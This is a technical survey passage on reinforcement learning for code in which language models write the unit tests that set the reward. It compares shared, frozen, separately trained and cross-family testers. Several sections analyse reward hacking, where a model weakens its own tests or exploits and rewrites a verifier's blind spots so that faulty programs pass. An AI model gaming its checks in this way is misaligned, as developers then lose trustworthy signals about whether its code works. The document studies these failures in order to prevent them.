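# Frozen, separately trained and cross-family test writers in reinforcement learning for code

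## Background: training a code model on tests that a model wrote

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number, the reward, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a language model learns to write code this way, the reward usually comes from running its programs on tests. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) scored answers to programming-contest questions against a suite of predefined test cases. Good test suites are scarce, however, and developers increasingly have a language model write the tests too. The code-writing model under training is the *policy*, and the model that writes the tests is the *tester*, whether or not it shares weights with the policy. When the tester's tests set the reward, the training process has no other evidence about which programs work, so errors in the tests directly affect what the policy learns.

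### From test results to a training signal

One round of training starts with a task description, such as a contest problem. The policy writes a group of different programs for it (*DeepSeek-R1* drew 16 answers per question). A sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad program can do no damage, runs each program on the tests, and the outcomes fix its reward. Many systems then apply group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares every program with the others in its group. For G programs with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of program i is

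A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A program that scores above the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes the tokens (word fragments) of that program likelier. A program below the average becomes less likely. Two brakes keep each update small: a cap on the gain from shifting any token's probability, and a penalty when the policy drifts far from an earlier copy of itself. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's average as its yardstick and saves the cost of that network.

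Only differences in reward within a group affect training. If every program passes, or every program fails, all the numerators are zero and the policy learns nothing from the task in that round. Implementations set a small minimum for the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

Designers also have to decide how to combine several test results into one reward. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, gave a program 1 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, rewarded it with the fraction of tests passed. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, compromised by giving 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the pass rate in between. They wanted a reward that would tolerate a few wrong tests, since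 filtering never removes all of them.

### What a test consists of, and why models write them

A unit test checks one small piece of a program. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides an executable test into a setup, an input and an oracle, which judges the result. Most of this research uses self-contained functions and contest problems, whose tests need little or no setup and consist mainly of an input and an expected output. In *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the tester writes each test as a single line of the form `assert func(args) == answer`.

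The expected output is the harder half of a test to write, because the tester has to work out the right answer, though only for one case. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system called CURE, points out that working out one answer can be much easier than writing a program that handles every case.

People can write good tests, but the work is slow because each test must be correct and the set must include the edge cases on which a subtly wrong program fails (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025, *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*). In early 2025, Zeng and colleagues reported that the largest available collection had about 25,000 problems, taken from contest websites. Wu and colleagues note that contest platforms often publish few tests or none, and *Code-A1* reports that even carefully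 curated benchmarks have three to five tests per question. A tester, by contrast, can write tests for any task that has a description.

Large developers have adopted this approach. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), internal models write several candidate tests per task, a majority vote selects among them, and reinforcement learning uses the selected tests, with no human annotation. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), agents write the tests for requests such as debugging or adding a feature to a code repository. *CodeMidas* (2026) also bases its reward on running synthesized tests, without a learned judge.

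### Sound tests, discriminating tests and the miss rate

A test is *sound* if its expected output is right, so that every correct program passes it. It is *discriminating* if it is sound and at least some faulty programs fail it. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express these properties as two conditions on a test with input I and expected output O. A trusted program C* must return O on I, and a faulty program C must return something else. *ATGen* (2025) measures the same properties with "IO accuracy", the share of tests with the right output, and "attack rate", the share that have the right output and also make a given buggy program fail.

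Unlike a test's soundness, which depends only on the task, its discrimination depends on which faulty programs it is run on. A test that catches a common mistake will catch nothing once the policy stops making that mistake.

The *miss rate* of a set of tests is the share of faulty programs that pass all of them. Lee and colleagues give an example of a closely related quantity, the tester's reward for discrimination. A tester writes five tests, of which three are sound, and four of six sampled programs fail at least one of the three, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.667. This reward doesn't determine the miss rate, which is one third if the remaining two programs are faulty and zero if they are correct. Measuring a miss rate therefore requires separate knowledge of which programs are faulty, which typically comes from a larger test suite that people wrote or checked.

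Adding tests lowers the miss rate, but by less than it would if the tests were independent. Suppose a faulty program passes any one sound test half the time. Ten independent tests would let through about one such program in a thousand. But tests from one tester are rarely independent, because they share the tester's *blind spots*, the kinds of input it never includes. If a tester never includes a negative number, ten of its tests will miss a fault that appears only with negative numbers, just as one would.

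According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, the reward reinforces a fault when a faulty program passes the tests, and punishes correct work when a correct program fails, usually because of an unsound test.

### A worked task

Take the task "return the largest number in a non-empty list". A correct program starts from the first number and keeps the largest it meets:

```python
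def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The faulty program is identical except for its second line, `best = 0`. It works on any list that contains a positive number and returns 0 when all the numbers are negative.

Suppose the policy has written four programs, one correct and three with this fault. The table gives the reward and advantage each program would receive if the tester had written only the test in that row.

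| Test | Kind | Correct program: output, reward, advantage | Each faulty program: output, reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9` | sound, does not separate them | 9, reward 1, advantage 0 | 9, reward 1, advantage 0 |
| `largest([-5, -2]) == -2` | sound and discriminating | −2, reward 1, advantage +1.73 | 0, reward 0, advantage −0.58 |
| `largest([-5, -2]) == -5` | unsound | −2, reward 0, advantage 0 | 0, reward 0, advantage 0 |
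| `largest([-5, -2]) == 0` | unsound | −2, reward 0, advantage −1.73 | 0, reward 1, advantage +0.58 |

With the discriminating test, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct program's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or 1.73. The test that expects −5 contains a plausible slip (5 is bigger than 2), and the policy learns nothing from that round. The test that expects 0 is worse because it contains the same mistake as the faulty program and so trains the policy to make that mistake.

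A missed fault does the most harm in a group where some programs pass the test and others fail. In the table, all four programs pass the easy test that expects 9, so it appears harmless. If one of the three faulty programs is replaced with one that crashes, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The other two faulty programs then have an advantage of +0.58, the same as the correct one, and the update makes all three more likely.

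The choice between an all-or-nothing reward and a fractional one also matters. If the tests expecting 9, −2 and −5 are used together, no program passes all three, so an all-or-nothing reward is 0 for every program and the one unsound test cancels the effect of the two sound ones. A fractional reward gives the correct program 2/3 and the faulty ones 1/3, which leads to the same advantages as the discriminating test alone. However, a fractional reward does not protect against every unsound test. If the test expecting −5 is replaced with the one expecting 0, all four programs pass two of the three tests and the training signal disappears again.

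### Checking tests against a reference solution

Many systems guard against unsound tests with a *reference solution*, a program that the designers trust to solve the task. They run it on the test's input and compare its output with the expected one. Before scoring any program, Lee and colleagues discard each test that the reference solution fails. *Code-A1* instead repairs such a test if its input runs, replacing the wrong expected output with the reference solution's output. The tester then contributes little more than a well-chosen input. In the worked task, this repair would turn the test that expects −5 into the discriminating test that expects −2.

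A test that matches a reference solution can still be wrong. The solution may reflect a misreading of the task, or the test may require a detail of the solution that the task leaves open. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sorting task that doesn't specify the order of items with equal keys. A test that requires one particular order will reject correct programs that put those items in a different order.

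Without a reference solution, designers fall back on agreement between models. Zeng and colleagues had another model write a program for each task and dropped every test the program failed. Wu and colleagues ran several models' programs on each input and took the most common output as the expected one. Agreement filters out one-off errors but not shared ones. If most of the voting programs started from `best = 0`, the vote on `[-5, -2]` would be 0, and the harmful test would be kept. CURE instead treats the tests that come with the dataset as correct and uses them to decide which programs are right. It then judges each new test by how those programs perform on it.

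### White-box and black-box test writing

In *black-box* test writing, the tester sees only the task description. In *white-box* test writing, it also sees the candidate program being tested. This helps in the worked task, where the line `best = 0` strongly suggests testing an all-negative list. A tester with only the description might not include one.

Black-box tests are more practical because one set serves every program in the group, while white-box tests must be written anew for each program. They also keep the tester from seeing the candidate's errors. Liang and colleagues warn that copying a program's own output into the expected value can hide the violation that the test should reveal. Here, such copying would produce the test that expects 0.

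Zhang and colleagues take a middle approach. They give their tester faulty programs that a model wrote in advance for this purpose, and the tester has to find inputs that make them fail. They never give it the code that the policy is currently writing.

The information a tester is given when it writes tests can differ from the information used to train it. Lee and colleagues' tester writes tests from the description alone, but its training reward came from running reference solutions.

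### Four ways to arrange policy and tester

A *shared tester* is the policy itself, prompted to write tests, so its weights change as the policy trains. CURE and TCS (Xu and colleagues) both work this way. Sharing weights could let the model earn reward by writing easier tests, but in both systems the policy's own reward comes only from the dataset's tests.

A *frozen tester* is a test-writing model whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Often it writes all its tests before training starts, and the policy trains on the stored tests. The policy cannot influence these tests, but they may become inadequate as it improves.

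A *separately trained tester* has its own weights and reward, usually for finding faults. Lee and colleagues alternate between training a tester to expose faulty programs and training a policy to pass the tests. *Code-A1* trains the two models together with opposed rewards.

A *cross-family tester* comes from a different developer or pretraining lineage than the policy, and is used in the hope that it does not share the policy's blind spots.

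The labels "frozen", "separately trained" and "cross-family" describe whether a tester changes, what it learns from and where it came from, so more than one can apply to the same tester. Zeng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the tests in advance for policies from Alibaba's Qwen family, so their tester was both frozen and cross-family. A separately trained tester can start from the same model as the policy, as in *Code-A1*, where both models start from the same Qwen checkpoint.

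| System | Tester | Sees the candidate program | Check on expected outputs | What rewards the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, Wang and colleagues | shared | no | programs that pass the dataset's tests | the dataset's tests |
| TCS, Xu and colleagues | shared | yes | reference solution | the dataset's tests |
| Lee and colleagues | separately trained | no | reference solution | the tester's sound tests |
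| *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues | separately trained, same family | yes | reference solution | the tester's checked tests, new and previously failed |
| Zeng and colleagues | frozen, cross-family | no | a program by a Qwen model | the tester's tests, or a reward model trained with them |
| Wu and colleagues | frozen, cross-family | no | vote among several models' programs | the tester's tests |

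Models from different families can also contribute to the same test. Zeng and colleagues used a Qwen model as their filter, from the same family as their policies. In *X-Coder*, a DeepSeek model wrote the inputs, while programs from both DeepSeek and Qwen models voted on the outputs. In the four systems above these two, the tester relies on a trusted program or test suite, which keeps unsound tests largely under control. The main remaining risk there is that a test is correct but too easy.

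## Why a model that writes both code and tests may weaken the tests

*Test weakening* is a drift during training, deliberate or not, towards tests that faulty programs pass. It is a particular concern with a shared tester, which has several ties to the policy, each of which can weaken the tests in a different way.

### Four ties between policy and tester

If the policy and tester share weights, an update that changes how the model writes programs also changes how it writes tests, in unintended ways. If they share a reward, the tester is rewarded when the policy's programs pass. If the tester can see the candidate program, it can avoid inputs on which the program fails, or copy a wrong output into the expected value. If the policy and tester learned from the same data, they are likely to overlook the same cases, so the tester may leave out inputs that the policy failed to handle.

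When the same model writes both code and tests, the shared weights and reward can make the tests worse as training goes on. Seeing the program while writing tests and sharing a training history with the code writer can weaken the tests from the first step, even if the test writer is never updated.

| Arrangement | Shared weights | Shared reward | Sight of the program | Common history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
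| Shared tester, each role credited separately | remains | cut | depends on the prompt | remains |
| Frozen copy of the policy | cut once training starts | cut | cut if the tests are written in advance | remains |
| Separately trained tester from the same base model | cut | cut | depends on the prompt | remains |
| Frozen tester from another family | cut | cut | cut if the tests are written in advance | reduced |

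A frozen tester receives no reward, so it does not share one with the policy. A separately trained tester that starts from the same checkpoint as the policy starts with the same gaps. Of the three kinds of tester, only one from another model family has a training history less like the policy's, and even then developers train on much of the same public code. Some changes don't require a second model. A designer can change the prompt to hide the program from the model while it writes tests, or remove the shared reward by changing how the algorithm assigns credit.

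### What a joint reward favours

Let P be the share of tests that the policy's programs pass, and V the share of the tester's tests that are sound. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues use these rewards for a task with no stored failures from earlier rounds:

code role: P

test role: α·V + (1 − α)·(1 − P)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much soundness counts relative to difficulty. Suppose that a single model, instead of *Code-A1*'s two, plays both roles and receives the sum:

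P + α·V + (1 − α)·(1 − P) = α·(P + V) + (1 − α)

The last term is a constant. Each unit increase in P raises the code role's reward by 1 and lowers the test role's reward by 1 − α, so the total rises by α. For any α above 0, the total is therefore highest when every test is sound and every program passes. The model can achieve this with correct programs or with easy tests, and easy tests are much simpler to learn to write. At α = 0 the sum is always 1, and the model learns nothing from it.

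The task of returning the largest number in a list shows the conflict. As before, one of four programs is correct and three start from `best = 0`, so they fail on all-negative lists. With α = 0.5, two sound test suites would earn the following:

| Test suite | P | V | Code role | Test role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lists that contain a positive number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| all-negative lists | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.125 |

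The test role's own reward favours the suite that exposes the fault, while the sum favours the suite that hides it.

Giving difficulty a heavier weight would not solve the problem. If the test role earned w·(1 − P) for difficulty, the sum of the two roles' rewards would contain the term (1 − w)·P. Easy tests would raise that sum if w were below 1, and if w were above 1, the sum would rise when programs fail, so the model could gain by writing worse programs.

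The derivation doesn't depend on whether the tester sees the program. A tester with only the task description can still choose inputs that almost any program handles. Seeing the program makes it easier to find a test that program will pass. Wang and colleagues assert that showing the tester the program leads to "self-collusion", but their single-model baseline could not test this because it never showed the tester any code.

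### Crediting each role separately

The argument assumes that the test role is paid for passing code. Most systems with a shared tester don't do this. Each program and each set of tests is a separate output with its own advantage, and the update to the shared weights θ follows the direction

A_code · ∇ log π_θ(program | task) + A_test · ∇ log π_θ(tests | task)

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to an output, and ∇ marks the direction in which a small change of the weights raises that probability fastest. The update pushes a set of tests to become likelier only if A_test is positive. If the designer computes A_test by comparing the test role's own reward across several sets of tests for the same task, passing code can only count against a set. In the example, the all-negative suite earns 0.875 and the easy suite 0.5, so the update favours the all-negative one. The code role's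 higher reward on the easy tests never reaches the tokens of those tests. It doesn't even help the programs, because all four pass and their advantages are zero.

CURE rewards the model separately for its programs and its tests. It computes advantages for the programs and updates the weights, then does the same for the tests. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives each role its own reward, and alternates between the roles from one training step to the next. Neither system updates the weights to maximize the sum of the two rewards.

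A joint reward is more plausible when a model writes a program and its tests in a single output, because GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. This would apply to a coding agent that edits a repository, writes tests for its own edit and then receives one reward based on those tests. Separating the roles largely removes the incentive to collude, and any weakening in such systems must have another cause.

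### CURE: rewarding a shared tester for telling programs apart

One such cause is rewarding tests only for soundness. CURE (2025) addresses this problem. For each task, a single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The system runs every program on every test and records the results in a matrix with a row for each program, a column for each test, and a 1 for each pass. Additional columns hold the results on the dataset's own tests.

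Wang and colleagues derive the tester's reward from a practical use of the matrix, which is to pick the program that passes the most generated tests. They ask how likely a correct program is to beat a faulty one in this count. Three probabilities matter:

- p_u, the probability that a generated test is sound
- p_01, the probability that a faulty program passes a sound test
- p_00, the probability that a faulty program passes an unsound test

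They assume that a correct program passes every sound test and fails every unsound one. Each test then changes the correct program's lead by +1, 0 or −1. The lead grows by 1 if the test is sound and the faulty program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It shrinks by 1 if the test is unsound and the faulty program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. The average change per test is

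μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

If μ is positive, the correct program wins with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), which approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows. A higher μ means fewer tests are needed, so the tester should maximize μ. Sound tests raise μ only to the extent that faulty programs fail them.

The proof assumes the tests are drawn independently, but tests from one model rarely are. If the tester always misses a particular fault, p_01 is 1 for that fault, μ cannot be positive, and more tests do not help.

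CURE estimates μ from the matrix to reward individual tests. It counts a program as correct if the program passes all the dataset's tests. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test's reward is the number of faulty programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of faulty programs that pass it. The next table applies this rule to the four tests from the worked task, again with one correct program and three faulty ones. It also shows the rewards under a simpler rule, which gives a test 1 if all correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise.

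| Test | Simple reward | Advantage | CURE's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9` | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| `largest([-5, -2]) == -2` | 1 | +1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| `largest([-5, -2]) == -5` | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| `largest([-5, -2]) == 0` | 0 | −1 | −3 | −1.41 |

The simple rule reinforces the easy test as strongly as the one that exposes the fault. Since easy tests are also less likely to contain a mistake, a tester trained this way would probably write more and more of them. Wang and colleagues warn that the simple rule encourages trivial or overly permissive tests. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with the simple rule and, separately, with CURE's. Under the simple rule, faulty programs passed a sound test 42.2% of the time and an unsound one 14.7%, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's rule. The simple rule therefore produced a less discriminating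 tester than CURE's did, though this comparison doesn't show that the tester became less discriminating than it was before training.

The main runs used about 4,500 of the easier problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Averaged over the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and five benchmarks, the share of sound tests rose by 37.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points for a single program and by 9.0 points when the model used 16 of its own tests to choose the best of 16 programs. On LiveBench, for example, the 14B model's share of sound tests rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, and its share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 47.5%.

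Easy tests are more often correct, so a rise in soundness alone would not rule out weaker tests. Better selection among 16 programs is stronger evidence, but the programs improved too. The most informative result comes from using a 4B version of the model to write tests for programs by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Selecting programs with its tests yielded correct ones 5.5 points more often than using GPT-4o-mini's own tests, and also more often than using tests from Qwen3-4B, the model it was trained from. GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs in every case, so these gains must come from the tests, and training one model to write both code and tests had made its tests better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones.

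In CURE, however, the model had little opportunity to raise its code reward by writing easier tests, because only the dataset's tests determine that reward. Even if CURE had credited each test with the sum of the code and test rewards, easier tests would not have increased the code reward.

CURE's tester can also inherit the weaknesses of the dataset's tests. Suppose those tests include no all-negative list, and the four programs are one correct program, two that start from `best = 0` and one that crashes. CURE counts the first three as correct. The easy test that expects 9 earns 1, because only the crashing program fails it. The sound test on `[-5, -2]` earns 0, because two supposedly correct programs fail it. The update then favours the easy test over the one that catches the bug, even though each role receives only its own reward.

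### Rewards for agreement and side effects of shared weights

*ZeroCoder* uses no trusted tests or reference solutions, so the policy's reward depends on tests that the same model wrote. A selection rule uses the matrix of which programs pass which tests to pick a consensus set of programs that seem likely to be correct. Each program in the set gets a reward of 1, and a test gets 1 if a program drawn at random from the set passes it. Both roles are therefore rewarded for agreement, even with separate credit, and a test that checks nothing, such as `assert True`, would get the full reward.

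To counter this, Fan and colleagues use mutation testing. A tool makes many small changes to the consensus program, of the kind that might introduce a bug, and a test's reward increases with the number of altered copies it rejects. The weight on this part of the reward rises from 1 to 1.5 during training. In one comparison, they removed this part while training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with a version of the system that also had ten labelled problems. The average coding score fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, close to the untrained model's 34.7%, so nearly all the benefit of training depended on this part of the reward. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tester had produced trivial tests from which the policy could learn little, though the coding score is only indirect evidence of this.

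A tester that shares no weights with the coder can also write weak tests if its own reward favours them. When Wang and colleagues set α to 1 in *Code-A1*, so that the tester was rewarded only for soundness, it converged on trivial tests.

Because the weights are shared, training a model to write code can also change the tests it writes, even without an incentive to change them. Fan and colleagues trained three models only to write code, with no reward for test writing, and then measured how well they wrote tests. In one version, the untrained model wrote a fixed set of tests before training, while in the other, the system generated new tests during training. The scores below average the tests' accuracy and their success at rejecting altered programs over two benchmarks.

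| Model | Before training | After training on fixed tests | After training on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 17.6 | 24.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.8 | 35.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 43.6 | 44.7 | 44.8 |

Only Qwen3-4B got worse at writing tests, and it declined more in the run with fixed tests. In that run, the tests it wrote later did not affect any reward, so it had nothing to gain from weakening them. The decline therefore looks like a side effect of training on code. The tests mainly became less sound. On LiveCodeBench, the share with the right output fell from 99.4% to 57.7% in the run with fixed tests and to 81.9% in the other run. The share of altered programs that a test rejected also fell, from an already low 9.3% to 3.7% and 7.9%, respectively.

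Training a model for a second role can also move its weights in ways that disturb the first. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) found about 34 times as much drift in a 3B model when it also learned to compare and repair programs. How much such drift harms a tester seems to depend on the model, and three models are too few to predict which ones will be affected.

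### Tests written from faulty code

Seeing the program can lead a tester to write weaker tests even without any training. If the program is faulty, the tester may mistake its behaviour for the intended behaviour and write a test that the faulty program passes.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured this with 11 models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave each model a task description alone, or with a correct or faulty program, and ran the resulting tests on known correct and faulty code. Averaged over three benchmarks of short programming tasks, the results were:

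| Prompt | Tests with the right output | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and correct program | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Description and faulty program | 47.1% | 38.1% |

Tests written with a faulty program as input were much less accurate than tests written from the description alone, but only slightly worse at detecting faults.

The study's best-known figure, 47% worse bug detection on real-world code, compares a detection rate of 13.5% for tests written from correct code with 7.1% for tests written from faulty code. These rates count a set of tests only if every test in it is right. When Huang and colleagues counted all the right tests individually, the rates were 35.3% and 31.0%, a relative loss of about 12%. The comparison used only 41 tasks, selected from almost a thousand because the models wrote at least one correct test for them.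 The prompts contained no task description.

In the same study, showing a model faulty code from elsewhere reduced the accuracy of its tests by 17.1 percentage points relative to showing it correct code, while showing it faulty code it had written itself reduced accuracy by 8.5 points. Models were therefore not especially prone to copying errors from their own programs. However, the study measured only the accuracy of the tests, and a model could write accurate tests that still miss the faults characteristic of its own code.

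Filtering tests against the current program can make copying much worse. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, studied tools that discard or rewrite any test that the current program fails. They ran the tools on 287 faulty programs by first-year programming students. Of the test suites that the tools kept, 59.6% for CoverAgent and 68.1% for CoverUp passed on the faulty program and failed on the reference solution. GitHub Copilot, which did not filter its tests this way, produced such suites for only 4.2% of the programs. For 67.6%, its suite failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, as a useful suite should. A training system that checked the soundness of tests against the policy's own programs would apply the same kind of filter at every step.

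Later work has confirmed that faulty code misleads testers, and has measured the effect more precisely. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, count a test as misguided only if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. One earlier measure counted every test that passed on the faulty code, but they found that more than 90% of those tests also pass on the corrected code, because they don't exercise the fault.

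Their study used 11 newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and 318 Java methods with real bugs. When the prompt contained the faulty version of a method, 3.84% of tests were misguided and 2.98% exposed the bug, compared with 0.46% and 8.51% when it contained the corrected version. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, wrote more misguided tests from faulty code than other models (4.61% against 2.94%). Greater ability does not seem to protect a tester that reads the candidate program, since the models that wrote the most misguided tests from faulty code also tended to write the most bug-exposing tests from corrected code.

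The corrected version shows the tester the right behaviour, so a fairer baseline is a prompt that gives only the method's signature and surroundings, without its code or a description of it. With this prompt, models on average exposed the bug in 55 of the 318 methods, compared with 45 when they saw the faulty code, and wrote misguided tests for 29 methods instead of 62.

Zhao and colleagues did better still by having a model first describe what the method was meant to do, then giving the tester that description instead of the code. This exposed the bug in 73 methods, compared with 52 when the prompt contained both the description and the faulty code. Testing researchers have started to take similar precautions. For example, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes withholding the faulty program while a model writes the expected outputs. But *On the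 Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults instead of 25%, and *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, still lists assertions that agree with faulty programs as a central challenge.

In reinforcement learning, a system can undo much of this damage by repairing tests with a reference solution. A misguided test already contains an input on which the faulty and correct programs differ, so correcting its expected output makes it expose the fault. In the Java study, perfect repair of the misguided tests would raise the share of bug-exposing tests from 2.98% to 6.8% for testers given faulty code and from 8.51% to 9.0% for those given corrected code, closing most of the gap between them.

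### No direct measurement of collusion

No published experiment appears to have shown a shared tester weakening its tests because easier tests raised the policy's reward. The three systems that come closest each lack a necessary condition. CURE does not use its generated tests to reward the policy. The single-model baseline in *Code-A1* does not show the tester the candidate program. *ZeroCoder* uses tests from the policy's own model to reward the policy, but it also rewards the tester for rejecting altered programs, and its tests mostly became more discriminating. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the share of altered programs that a test rejected on MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, rose from 14.6% to between 35.7% and 37.3%, depending on the selection rule.

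A direct experiment would train copies of one model with joint credit and others with separate credit. In each group, some copies would see the programs and others would not. At regular intervals, the experiment would measure what share of a fixed set of faulty programs the tests missed. Measuring soundness separately would show whether the tests were becoming easy or wrong.

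## Freezing the test writer

Freezing the tester removes two of its four links to the policy, the shared weights and the shared reward. Training can no longer change the tester, but the policy can still learn to write programs whose faults the tester misses.

### Three ways to freeze a tester

The simplest way to freeze a test writer is to have it write all the tests before training and store them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a fixed 32-billion-parameter model writes ten candidate input generators for each problem. Each generator is a small program that produces many test inputs. The pipeline keeps a set of tests only if its generator runs and at least two verified human solutions agree on every output. Such strict checks are practical because they run only once. Stored tests can train a policy nearly as well as human-written ones. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues'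 policy reached 55.4% average accuracy when trained with tests that an untrained tester had written in advance, compared with 56.2% with human-written tests.

The drawback is that the policy faces the same tests each time a task repeats. It never sees them, but the rewards reveal which programs pass, so over many attempts it can learn what a particular suite accepts. The training schedule determines how many attempts it gets. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9B model to fix bugs in code repositories for 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task. They used 512 tasks, so each task came up 2.5 times on average and the policy had about 20 graded attempts at it. A longer run on fewer tasks would give the policy much more opportunity to memorize what the tests accept.

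Some systems freeze only the test inputs. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), a model trains on the same problems it has to solve. It writes a set of inputs for each problem before training and reuses them at every step. There are no expected outputs. The reward depends only on the outputs that the candidate programs produce on these inputs, so the standard of correctness changes as the policy changes.

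The second way is to keep a frozen model running and have it write new tests each time a task returns, which makes the tests harder to memorize. This takes more memory and compute, because the system must hold a second model and generate and check tests throughout training. On the schedule above, the tester would write 1,280 suites instead of 512, or 10,240 if it wrote separate tests for every program. The tester can be much smaller than the policy, though. Wang and colleagues used the 4B model they had trained with CURE to write the tests used to reward a 14B model, and the gains were comparable to those from the dataset's own tests.

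New tests help with faults that the tester catches only some of the time. Suppose that one in ten of its suites for the largest-number task includes an all-negative list. A stored suite then has a 90% chance of missing the `best = 0` fault, and a suite that misses it will miss it in every round. Over 20 rounds, a tester that writes a new suite each time would catch the fault at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the tester never writes an all-negative list, new suites are no better than a stored one at catching this fault.

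The third way is to take a snapshot of the policy after a warm-up. The policy writes its own tests for the first part of training. The designer then copies its weights and uses the copy as the tester for the rest of training, to get a tester that has kept up with the policy's early changes. A snapshot can take little storage if training changes only an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to a fixed base model, because the copy then needs only a second adapter. As before, whether the policy can memorize the tests depends on whether the snapshot writes them once or continually. The model is a shared tester during the warm-up, so the snapshot preserves any damage that training has already done to its test writing.

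### Rewriting a judge and exploiting it

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains language models on their own verdicts, explains that a policy can gain reward from a fixed verifier only by producing outputs the verifier already scores highly. If the policy and verifier share weights, the policy can also gain reward by making the verifier more permissive. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, call these two routes *exploiting* and *rewriting*. Freezing the test writer prevents rewriting. The policy can still exploit the test writer without access to its weights, because the policy tries many programs and training reinforces the ones that pass.

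When tests miss a fault, a policy's reward can rise much more than its share of correct programs. Suppose that on a hard task, 10% of a policy's programs are correct, 30% have a fault that the tests miss, and 60% fail the tests. If training then raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor until all programs pass, 25% of the programs will be correct and 75% will have the missed fault. The average reward will have risen from 0.4 to 1, but the share of correct programs will have risen only from 10% to 25%.

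In this calculation, faulty programs make up three quarters of the passing ones throughout. Their share would grow only if they had some further advantage, such as being easier to write. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. Their tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bugs with human-written tests, and at least 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed these tests before training were wrong. For 143 tasks, the researchers added tests that exposed some of the wrong patches. They ran the new tests on patches from policies trained only on the original tests. The new tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches on these tasks throughout the 80 steps, so the policies did not increasingly exploit these gaps. However, the run was short, and the new tests caught only about a quarter of the known wrong patches in a sample from training.

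A blind spot may be more dangerous if it is the same on every task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) starts with a model that sometimes gives the same wrong answer to every prompt, and varies the share of prompts on which a fixed verifier accepts that answer. When the verifier rejected the answer on at least some prompts, a policy that shared its parameters across prompts suppressed it more than a policy that learned each prompt separately. When the verifier accepted it on every prompt, the shared policy showed no clear change at one learning rate but strongly amplified the answer at the next higher one. A gap in one task's tests may therefore do less harm than a habit the test writer repeats on every task, such as never using negative numbers. SWE-Gym's tests come from different projects and probably share fewer such habits than tests written by a single model, which could help explain why the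 share of wrong patches stayed flat.

### Frozen and shared judges in image generation

Chen and Pan ran the most thorough comparison of a frozen and a shared judge, but they used image generators and a learned judge instead of code and executed tests. Their main model, Scale-RAE, has about 3.9 billion parameters and can both generate and interpret images, so it can judge its own images. It answers whether an image matches its prompt, and the reward is how strongly it favors the answer "yes". They trained it with GRPO for 2,000 steps, generating 12 images for one prompt at each step.

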